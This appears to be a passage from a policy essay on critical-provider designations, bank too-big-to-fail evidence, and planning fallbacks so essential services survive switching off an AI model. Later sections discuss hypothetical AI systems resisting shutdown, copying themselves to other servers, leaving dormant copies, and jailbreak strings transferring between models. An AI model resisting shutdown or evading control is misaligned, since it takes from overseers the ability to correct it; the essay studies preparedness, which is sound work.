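The first premise comes from the law. A provider fighting a British prohibition could quote the Treasury's opinion that the provider's failure might threaten the financial system. The second premise is about what people believe, which economists have studied in banking for more than a decade.

### What investors made of the lists of important banks

After the 2008 financial crisis, the G20 governments agreed on stricter rules for "global systemically important banks", the few dozen whose collapse would do the most damage. These banks hold extra capital, face closer supervision, and need a plan for winding them down without a public rescue. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators, has published their names every year since 2011. Governments wanted to end the belief that some banks were "too big to fail", because lenders who expect a rescue charge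 a bank less interest.

In *The perennial challenge to counter Too-Big-to-Fail in banking*, Moenninghoff, Ongena and Wieandt (2015) tested whether publishing the names of the banks covered by new rules worked against the aim of countering too-big-to-fail. They used an event study, which compares a share's movement around an announcement with the movement expected from the market that day. They studied the 300 largest banks from 52 countries and 12 announcements between 2008 and 2011, some about the new rules and others about which banks the rules would cover. The rules reduced the value of the affected banks, but naming the banks partly offset that loss.

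They then tested whether the gain came from an expected rescue. If it did, the label should add less value to government-owned banks, which investors already assume their government will save. Banks with more government ownership did gain less. Swiss Finance Institute's *Is the New Regulation for Global Systemically Important Banks Effective in Limiting* (2015), a summary of the study for practitioners, adds that banks facing higher capital surcharges also gained less. The credit rating of a bank's home country had no clear effect. This fits the rescue explanation less well, because a weak government's promise should be worth less, though investors may have expected European rescue funds to help.

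Option prices support the same conclusion. Some options pay out only if a share falls very far, and they cost more when investors fear a crash. Ngo and Puente-Moncayo (2023), in *What Can Volatility Smiles Tell Us About the Too Big to Fail*, used these prices to estimate how much investors feared a collapse at each American bank. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 treated every bank with more than $50 billion in assets as systemically important. The average estimate of this fear rose by 64.4% between 2001–2007 and 2010–2017 for banks below that threshold and hardly changed for banks above it.

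Stricter rules could also have made the large banks safer, so Ngo and Puente-Moncayo studied an event that changed the value of a rescue but not the rules: a rating agency's downgrade of US government debt in August 2011. Over the following month, the fear of collapse roughly tripled at banks above the size threshold, with no significant change at smaller ones. They also found no jump at $10 billion, where the rules tighten too.

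These are good tests of whether investors expected rescues, but weaker tests of whether designation caused that expectation. Banks with more than $50 billion in assets had already received 81.9% of the $204.9 billion that the government put into banks during the 2008 financial crisis, so investors could have learned from the bailouts which banks the government would save.

The European Banking Authority's first official list of banks that matter at national level, published on 25 April 2016, gives a clearer view of the effect of the label itself. *On Becoming an O-SII* (Andrieș, Nistor and colleagues, 2019) tracked the share prices of 54 of the listed banks. The prices fell at first, presumably because investors expected tighter regulation, and recovered within days. The cost of insuring the banks' debt likewise rose and then fell. Some banks were listed by formula and others on supervisors'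 judgement. Investors reacted more strongly to the second group, more negatively on the day and more positively later. A designation based on judgement gives outsiders more new information than one they could have calculated themselves, so the UK Treasury's designations may carry a stronger signal than the EU's, which start from published thresholds.

Other studies found less evidence of a market reaction. Andrieș and colleagues mention a study that detected no unusual returns for American banks after the first global list. *Do CDS markets care about the G-SIB status?* (Bellia, Heynderickx and colleagues, 2020) examined 46 European banks from 2009 to 2017. In the early years, the price of insuring debt moved less for listed banks than for others, but later lists produced no clear pattern. By then most names were the same as the year before, so the lists contained little news.

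The strongest evidence against this view is *The Decline of Too Big to Fail* (Berndt, Duffie and Zhu, 2025), which modelled the market value of six large American banks. According to the American Economic Association's *Still too big to fail?* (2025), investors put the chance that the government would let such a bank's creditors take the loss at about 5% before the financial crisis and 10% to 20% after it. Adjusted for insolvency risk, the banks' wholesale borrowing costs also rose by roughly 170%. So expectations of a rescue fell in the same years that governments began publishing the names of designated banks.

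This doesn't contradict Moenninghoff and colleagues. The label may have raised expectations of a rescue while the plans for winding banks down lowered them by more. All six banks were designated, so the model can't separate the two effects. The model still implies an average rescue probability of roughly 87%, and *Too-Big-to-Fail Banking in Europe* (2023), which draws on interviews and credit ratings, concludes that investors still expect governments to support Europe's largest banks.

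Two bank failures in March 2023 are better evidence of what governments do than the price data. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets, well above the 2010 line, but it was not designated because Congress had raised the line to $250 billion in 2018. The US government protected all its depositors anyway, including those far over the insurance limit. A week later Credit Suisse, which was on the global list, was failing too. Swiss officials had a plan for winding it down but instead arranged a sale to its rival UBS, backed by state guarantees. Credit Suisse stopped existing as an independent company, but customers of both banks kept their accounts.

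The third premise, that business concentrates, has the least support from banking. According to *The Impact of the Designation of G-SIBs*, designated banks slowed the growth of their balance sheets. Degryse, Mariathasan and Tang, in *GSIB Status and Corporate Lending*, found that designation cut syndicated lending to risky companies by 8%, and that those borrowers then grew more slowly than similar firms that borrowed from other banks. But a bank's capital surcharge rises with its importance, which gives it a reason to stay small. Neither the EU nor the UK imposes anything comparable on a cloud company that takes on more banks.

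### Four companies that lost the label

The Dodd-Frank Act also let a council of American regulators, chaired by the treasury secretary, designate nonbank financial companies for supervision by the Federal Reserve. The council designated four companies, all of which had lost the label within about five years of the first designation.

| Company | Designated | Released | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
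| GE Capital, General Electric's finance arm | July 2013 | June 2016 | It shed more than half its assets and the council released it |
| AIG, insurer | July 2013 | September 2017 | The council voted to release it |
| Prudential Financial, insurer | September 2013 | October 2018 | The council voted to release it |
| MetLife, insurer | December 2014 | March 2016 | A federal judge cancelled the designation |

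GE Capital is the best counterexample to the indispensability argument. In April 2015 General Electric announced that it would sell most of the business and ask the council to lift the designation. Over the next year GE Capital left consumer lending in the United States and relied much less on short-term borrowing, so its failure would have mattered much less by the time the council released it. General Electric also wanted to return to manufacturing, but the cost of supervision gave it another reason to make GE Capital easier to do without.

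MetLife sued to overturn its designation. The judge held that the council had broken its own guidance by not assessing how likely MetLife was to fall into financial distress, and that it should have considered what designation would cost the company. The government appealed, then dropped the appeal in January 2018. MetLife's shares rose about 5% on the day of the ruling, so its investors evidently valued freedom from the rules more than any implied promise of a rescue.

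A government can rescue a company it has not designated as important. The US government committed up to about $182 billion to saving the insurer AIG in 2008 and 2009, before the Financial Stability Oversight Council existed to designate it.

The four cases show that an American authority can take back a public statement that a company is dangerously important. Politics helped, because AIG and Prudential were released under an administration that wanted lighter regulation, and Prudential hadn't shrunk the way GE Capital had. The cases are much weaker evidence about emergency withdrawal. None of the four companies failed while designated, so nobody found out whether officials would have let one stop operating. General Electric could also lose its designation by selling loans to lenders that wanted them, while a cloud company would have to turn away customers.

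### What cloud companies and their customers have done

Most companies on the EU's first list responded politely or did not respond. National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* reports that the London Stock Exchange Group and Google Cloud welcomed designation, Microsoft promised to comply with European law, and Amazon had been preparing for it. None of them told customers that the EU would now keep the provider's service running.

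Providers' responses to the British announcement in July 2026, quoted in Business News Wales' *UK Financial System Strengthened With New Safeguards for Major Technology Providers* (2026), were slightly warmer. Microsoft recalled more than 40 years of work with government agencies and called its designation "a new chapter in this relationship". Google Cloud hoped the regime would increase "understanding, transparency, and trust". Both statements present supervision as a partnership with the state, as a company hoping to profit from the label would want to do, but they could equally be what any company writes about a new regulator.

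British regulators forbid a critical third party, or anyone acting for it, to indicate or imply that designation means the regulators approve of or endorse the company. It can still say that the Treasury has designated it. DORA seems to have no equivalent rule, and it requires the provider to tell its financial customers about the designation.

The British rule stops a cloud company from claiming that regulators consider its service good, but it does not address the problem for emergency withdrawal. Customers can still infer from designation alone that the state could not do without the service. The Treasury's statement that designation implies no judgement on quality does not correct that inference. A more useful rule would require each notice of designation to include a sentence explaining that regulators may order the service to stop and that customers must be ready for it.

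Mondaq's legal briefing *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026) warns financial firms not to treat designation as a substitute for managing their own suppliers, and advises them to check that their exit arrangements are still adequate.

No published figures seem to show customers moving towards designated providers. Any such shift would probably take longer to appear, because cloud contracts run for years. The latest EU registers show contracts as they stood six weeks after the first list came out. The next filing, in 2027, will be the first to cover a full year after the list.

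Share prices don't help answer the question either. Asianet Newsable's *AMZN, MSFT, GOOG, ORCL Designated As Critical Third Parties In The UK* reports that on the day of the announcement Oracle rose 1% and Microsoft 0.4%, while Alphabet and Amazon each fell 0.2%. Moves that small happen every day, the figures aren't adjusted for the wider market, and British banks account for a tiny share of these companies' sales. The bank studies worked because a rescue is worth a lot to a bank's shareholders and lenders. A cloud company's investors have no comparable stake in what the UK Treasury thinks of it, so any effect would have to appear among its customers.

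### Whether the label creates dependence or reveals it

Defenders of designation reply that banks depended on Amazon and Microsoft long before anyone named them critical, and that an authority's silence would not reduce that dependence. The Bank of England's committee raised its concern about cloud concentration in 2021, five years before the first British designation. In International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*, Sarah Breeden says the reason for overseeing these companies is that embedding them in financial institutions creates new systemic risks.

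Competitors of the dominant cloud companies were also complaining about concentration before designation. Verdict's *UK to regulate major cloud firms to boost financial system resilience* (2026) cites a March 2026 survey in which 71.2% of British cloud providers called for urgent regulatory action, and nearly three-quarters expected the dominant companies to strengthen their position without it. The Open Cloud Coalition, a lobby group that includes Google Cloud, commissioned the survey while the competition authority was considering action against Microsoft and Amazon, so it had an interest in the result.

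The reply is largely right about where the dependence came from. The rescues of AIG and Silicon Valley Bank's depositors also suggest that governments decide whether to step in by looking at who will be hurt, and pay little attention to whether a firm has been designated.

But an accurate list can still change what banks do. Before November 2025, each bank knew its own cloud supplier but could only guess at its rivals'. The list published that month confirmed which suppliers a large part of the sector relied on. A cautious bank might leave a listed supplier, because in a crisis the supplier's other customers would be seeking the same alternatives. A less cautious bank might stay, reasoning that regulators can punish one bank for an outage but would have to help if two hundred were affected. In the second case, designation adds to the sector's dependence on the listed suppliers.

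The two explanations predict different things, some of which researchers could check.

| What to observe | If the label only reveals dependence | If the label adds to it |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of a provider just over the designation threshold and one just under it | About the same | The designated provider pulls ahead |
| Customers' spending on backups for the newly designated provider | Unchanged or higher | Lower |
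| Customers' behaviour when a provider loses the label | Little change | Some leave or buy a backup |
| Regulators' speed against two equally dangerous providers with equally dependent customers | The same | Slower against the designated one |

The most practical comparison is between suppliers just above and just below the threshold. One supplier might serve 10.5% of EU banks and meet all the other tests, while an otherwise similar one serves 9.5%. If both reach 13% three years later, designation probably made no difference. If the first reaches 16% and the second 11%, designation is a likely cause. Bellia and colleagues used a version of this approach, concentrating on banks that might or might not have made the list. The registers hold the necessary data, and the European supervisors could run the comparison without publishing any bank's contracts. However, the first list of designated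 providers has only 19 companies, so there may be hardly any near the threshold, and one large contract could change the result.

Differences between countries offer another test. The UK designated BlackRock in November 2026, but BlackRock was not on the EU's first list. If British institutions began to rely on its Aladdin software more heavily than similar EU institutions, and had not done so before the designation, the designation would be a plausible explanation. This comparison will end if the EU adds BlackRock to its next list.

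The Financial Times published a supposed list of important banks in November 2009, two years before the official one. Andrieș and colleagues count 19 of its 24 names on the official list. The other five were for a while thought to be on the list without having that status. Degryse and colleagues used this leak to separate the effect of being named from the effect of being large.

Until someone does similar research on cloud companies, the bank evidence supports only the modest claim that the label probably adds something to expectations of state support, and that the underlying dependence matters much more. The premise about officials' answerability has hardly been studied. I worry more about habit than law here, because a supervisor who has spent three years helping a cloud company avoid interruptions will find it strange to order one.

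### A company and one of its models

An AI developer sells several models, so officials could remove one without stopping the whole provider, which the discussion so far has not considered. Customers might reasonably expect the state never to let the developer fail, but to remove any one of its models at short notice. Anthropic retires old models every year, and people don't take that as a sign that the company is in trouble.

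British oversight covers only a designated company's systemic services to the financial sector, according to National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System* (2026), but the published regulations name only the company. A bank that sees only the name may assume the designation covers every product it buys from that company, including a chatbot the Treasury never considered.

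The effect of designation also depends on how officials describe the critical service. Suppose the Treasury designated Modelco, the fictional developer from the earlier examples, and listed "fraud screening" as its critical service. Modelco could withdraw a dangerous model, replace it with an older one, and still provide the listed service. If the Treasury listed the current model instead, withdrawing it would interrupt a designated critical service, and customers would have a reason to think the model was permanent.

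The EU's AI Act applies its "systemic risk" label to models, and the label means nearly the opposite of a critical-provider designation. It marks a model that officials may have to restrict, so a sensible customer would arrange a substitute. One developer could receive both labels, as a company that finance can't do without and as the maker of a model that the Commission might recall. Its customers would then have warning that any protection from removal covers the company and not the model.

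This distinction is weakest when a developer runs nearly everything on one underlying model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A flaw in that model could affect most of the developer's products at once. If the older models were no longer available, officials would face the same choice they face with a whole company, and a designation meant for the developer would in practice protect the model.

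## Keeping essential services running while an AI system is switched off

A public authority designates an AI developer as critical because of the work the developer's models do for others, such as screening payments or forecasting electricity demand. If the authority protected that work directly, it could have a dangerous model removed as soon as something else could do the job. It would need to know what each function delivers, how long people can manage without it, and what could take over, such as an older model, a rival developer's model, conventional software or people working by hand.

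### How long a function can stop

British regulators already address part of this problem by requiring financial firms to set an impact tolerance for their important business services. The PRA expects these services to form a "relatively short list". Its *Impact tolerances* defines an impact tolerance as the maximum tolerable level of disruption, measured by a length of time and any other relevant metric. A bank might decide that its customers can go without card payments for at most two hours. The same limit applies whether the cause is a flood, a cyberattack or an order to stop using a model.

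The PRA sets the limit on disruption at the point where any more would threaten the firm's safety and soundness. The FCA, quoted in Mazars' *Operational resilience*, sets it where any more could cause clients intolerable harm or endanger the financial system. A large bank could probably survive a week without card payments, but some of its customers couldn't buy food on the second day. The FCA's version suits an AI withdrawal better because it includes harm to the people who lose the service.

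According to the regulators' guidance in the Association of Corporate Treasurers' *Impact tolerance*, the length of a disruption alone may not capture the damage, so a firm can also count transactions or customers. This matters when an AI system is switched off because a fallback often keeps the service running at lower quality.

The United States has a list of critical functions but no time limits. CISA's *National Critical Functions* lists 55 functions, including distributing electricity and routing internet traffic, whose "disruption, corruption, or dysfunction" would have a debilitating effect on the country. This wording is broader than the legal definition of critical infrastructure, which refers to incapacity and destruction, so it could cover a grid whose forecasts come from a faulty model even if every machine still works.

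According to the Congressional Research Service, policies centred on functions aim to make any single asset less critical, for example by building in spare capacity. GAO, Congress's audit office, found in 2022 that CISA was moving in this direction but could do more to communicate the change. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Launches CI Fortify Initiative to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* describes a more recent initiative that asks operators to identify their critical customers and services and plan to keep serving them while disconnected from outside suppliers. The initiative is meant for cyberattacks and focuses on the computers that control physical equipment, but a water company that followed the advice would also find it much easier to cope with losing an AI supplier.

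### One model, three functions

Suppose that Modelco, the fictional developer from the earlier examples, learns at 9 am on Monday 1 March 2027 that its main model is unsafe. The government orders it to switch the model off as fast as essential services allow. A bank uses the model to screen payments for fraud. A hospital uses it to write triage notes, which record how urgently each patient needs care. A grid operator uses it to forecast electricity demand and wind power.

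The model has to stay on for a function only if starting the fallback takes longer than the function can be interrupted. The shutdown must then be delayed by the difference between the two times.

| Function | Fallback | Tolerable outage | Time to start the fallback | Forced delay | Switch-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage notes | Nurses write them by hand | 30 minutes | 20 minutes | None | 9 am |
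| Fraud checks | Older software that follows fixed rules | 1 hour | 3 hours | 2 hours | 11 am |
| Grid forecasts | Conventional forecasting software | 4 hours | 10 hours | 6 hours | 3 pm |

Modelco can therefore cut off the hospital at 9 am, along with every customer that has no essential function, then the bank at 11 am and the grid operator at 3 pm. The hospital goes first, even though a triage mistake can kill someone, because its nurses can triage on paper. The full shutdown has to wait for the grid operator, whose engineers need until 7 pm to load recent weather and demand data into the old software and check the results. A forecast made at 3 pm remains usable until then.

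The times don't measure how well each fallback works or how long it can last. If the hospital sees 30 patients an hour and each handwritten note takes four minutes longer, it needs two extra nurses. If it can spare them for only 12 hours, it must have something else ready by 9 pm, perhaps a rival model that staff test during the day. The bank handles a million payments a day, and its old software flags 2% of them, or 20,000, but staff can check only 8,000. The bank could run the software on only the 300,000 largest payments and put a spending limit on the rest. That would produce 6,000 alerts, though some fraud would get through.

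The grid operator could also shorten its delay. It could give up the model at 9 am, use that morning's forecast until 1 pm, and then pay extra power stations to stand by until 7 pm in case demand was higher than forecast. The standby would cost €50,000 an hour, or €300,000 in total. If the operator had run the old software alongside the model every day, it would have had no gap to cover.

Switching off is harder to define for AI agents. In *The Law of Stop*, a study of legal powers to halt AI systems, Perez (2026) points out that stopping a model doesn't cancel the instructions it has already issued. If the bank also let an agent send payments, it would have to hold any still in the queue. Perez suggests the law could require a pause before certain actions become irreversible, such as holding a transfer before settlement.

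### Who should keep the model for longer

In the example, the grid operator keeps the model for six hours after everyone else loses it. This adds little risk if the danger is misuse by strangers, but much more if the model itself makes mistakes that could black out a city. The same applies to the infrastructure operators that got Mythos 5 back first in June 2026.

This conflict will come up often, because the customers with no quick fallback tend to be those that have built a model most deeply into their work and given it the most access. Suppose a mistake by the model could cause a blackout costing €500 million. Over the six hours, the expected loss is €3 billion multiplied by the chance of a blackout in any one hour, which equals the €300,000 cost of standby power when that chance is one in 10,000. If engineers think the risk is higher, the operator should stop using the model at 9 am and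 pay for standby power. The engineers would have to guess, because nobody has good statistics on a fault discovered that morning.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, would require the homeland security secretary, when writing rules for developers, to consider whether shutdown measures might disrupt critical infrastructure. Under the bill, a model is also out of control if it pursues goals nobody intended, for example by disobeying its operator "in a context relating to critical infrastructure". A model's use in the power grid can therefore be both a reason for caution about a shutdown and part of the grounds for ordering one.

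An exemption could come with restrictions. For example, the grid operator might keep a copy of the system that has no internet access and only produces forecasts, and have an engineer compare each forecast with the figures from similar days. These restrictions would work badly for an agent whose purpose is to take actions. An exemption should also have an end time based on how long the fallback takes to start. Otherwise, every customer will claim to have an essential function, and none will hurry to start the fallback.

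### Plans made before the emergency

The AI Kill Switch Act would require large developers to be able to stop a model, cut off particular users and shut the system down. The secretary could order any of these steps after a serious incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was still in committee on 26 November and that its sponsor, Ted Lieu, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. The bill covers systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. A company that defied an emergency order could pay up to $20 million a day.

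The bill addresses standby capacity in one line, which tells the secretary to consider requiring measures such as moving work that relies on the model onto a backup or an older version. Developers would also have to preserve the model's weights after an order, which would let them restore it later. But the bill doesn't require hospitals or grid operators to have a backup, and developers have to notify users only once the order has arrived. The emergency power also applies only after an incident has happened, so it would do little about the weapons model from the earlier examples.

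Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities should owe the public a defined minimum service during an AI interruption, enough to triage patients, authorise payments or maintain water supplies. The minimum would differ by sector. He finds no such duty in existing continuity law, although his examples are American. Since March 2025 British banks have had to show that they can stay within their impact tolerances through severe but plausible disruptions, which comes fairly close to such a duty for finance. Perez also wants a plan for interrupting an AI agent to be agreed before the agent's release and to bind every company whose help would be needed to shut it down.

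California may require AI developers to rehearse containing dangerous models. A state report recommends emergency powers to disable such models, according to *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. Developers would prepare containment procedures with their cloud providers, and independent experts would regularly test these procedures and check whether a model could resist shutdown or copy itself to other servers. The state would step in only if the company couldn't or wouldn't act, and its order would stay in force during any appeal. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he intends to work with the legislature to turn the recommendations into law.

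There is good reason to practise shutdowns. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, conclude that American officials could not lawfully cut a model's electricity quickly enough. In two recent events, data centres that lost their grid connection kept running on backup power. Colgan and colleagues also criticise current proposals for settling who should decide on a shutdown while neglecting how to carry it out. The tests in the California report would show only that the developer can stop the model. Testing whether the hospital can do without it requires switching it off there for an afternoon and seeing how the queue changes.

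Large banks have to prepare wind-down plans, known as living wills. An AI developer's version would list the functions that depend on each model, the customers that have a tested fallback, the order in which to cut customers off, and the older models it could bring back. It would also state how many requests those older models could handle.

Nobody seems to have published a full proposal for keeping essential services running while an AI system is switched off. The closest is from ControlAI, a campaign group that wants developers to obtain a licence before training very large models and to submit shutdown procedures with their application. This would help officials stop a model but not identify who depended on it. The UK already requires critical third parties to plan for the end of their services, which does more to address the effects on customers. But such plans may go unused. Swiss officials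 had one for Credit Suisse and didn't use it.

If a designation expired after, say, three years, officials would have to ask regularly whether the provider was still hard to replace. No published proposal seems to do exactly this. Perez suggests a similar rule for emergency stop orders, which would expire after a short period unless the authority showed again that they were necessary. He also discusses chips that stop working unless somebody renews their authorisation.

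Neither EU nor UK designations currently expire automatically. If they did, an overworked authority might let its supervision lapse by accident. It would be safer to let only the benefits, such as priority help and a place in the queue for grid power, expire automatically, and to keep supervision until officials decided to end it.

### When officials have lost control of a system

Switching off one company's model is a fairly mild emergency. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sets out how governments could respond to a more severe one, in which AI systems were operating outside anyone's control and regaining it would be extremely costly. It builds on 2025 plans from RAND, a policy research organisation, and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception.

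He mainly distinguishes between accidents and adversaries. For accidents, such as automated systems reacting to each other too fast for people to intervene, he recommends circuit breakers that trip automatically and reset quickly, like the halts in stock trading. Against a system that deliberately resists, officials would first isolate it, then cut off networks and computing, and finally shut down power and factories. They would keep these measures in place until they had removed the threat, because the system might have left dormant copies that would restart.

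That could take weeks, far longer than the hospital's 12 hours of extra nurses would cover, and a rival model would be useless if the network it ran on was off. Gruetzemacher therefore wants governments to invest in food supplies, medicines and spare power capacity. He argues that officials are more likely to order a shutdown if they know the harm will be manageable. This is an argument rather than a finding, but it is consistent with the point that a careful official needs stronger evidence to order a more harmful shutdown.

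Other work on emergency response pays less attention to keeping services running. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) argues that the US government might need information and legal powers before an emergency starts. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists which critical infrastructure to defend as a research question. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) considers shutdown technically fairly simple if the systems are confined to data centres. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says shutdown becomes harder once essential services depend on the system, so an off switch is most useful as part of a wider plan.

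### Cost, security and shared faults

Fallbacks cost money every year, and most organisations will rarely need one. Suppose the grid operator could keep its old forecasting software running for €200,000 a year and so avoid spending €300,000 on standby power in each emergency withdrawal. The software would pay for itself only if withdrawals happened more than twice every three years, and a company that expected fewer wouldn't buy it. But other people share the danger while the model stays on for six extra hours, which is the case for requiring the operator to keep a fallback or paying it to do so.

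A small clinic would find this much harder than a national grid company. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, advises organisations to plan for any shutdown, but a clinic's plan may be no more than a box of paper forms. Perez's minimum service reduces the burden, because the clinic has to keep treating urgent patients but not at its usual speed. Lost skills add to the difficulty. Nurses who haven't written a triage note in five years will take more than four extra minutes, and Gruetzemacher counts this kind of lost ability among the ways people could lose control of AI by accident.

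Attackers could target the shutdown system itself. Perez warns that if a model stops for anyone who gives a plausible command, an attacker can impersonate the authority, so someone must verify each order through a channel that the AI system can't reach. Fallback plans also need protection, because an attacker who learned that the grid operator can last four hours without forecasts, and needs ten to replace them, would know how long to keep the model offline. Old fallback software needs security updates too, which companies easily forget for a program they never use.

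The hardest objection to relying on a standby model is that it might have the same fault as the model it replaces. An older model from the same developer may share training data and methods with the one that failed. A rival's model is less closely related but not necessarily independent. In 2023 researchers found that strings of text designed to break the safeguards of openly available models also worked on several companies' chatbots, though much more often on some than on others. Nobody seems to have measured how often a dangerous fault in one frontier model also appears in the models its customers would switch to.

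If a particular test exposed the fault, engineers can run the same test on the standby, perhaps in an hour, before moving anyone to it. This doesn't work when a model has misbehaved for reasons nobody understands, so conventional software or manual work is then the safer choice. The grid operator should still find out who wrote its conventional software, because AI models now write a great deal of code and the faulty one may have written some of it.
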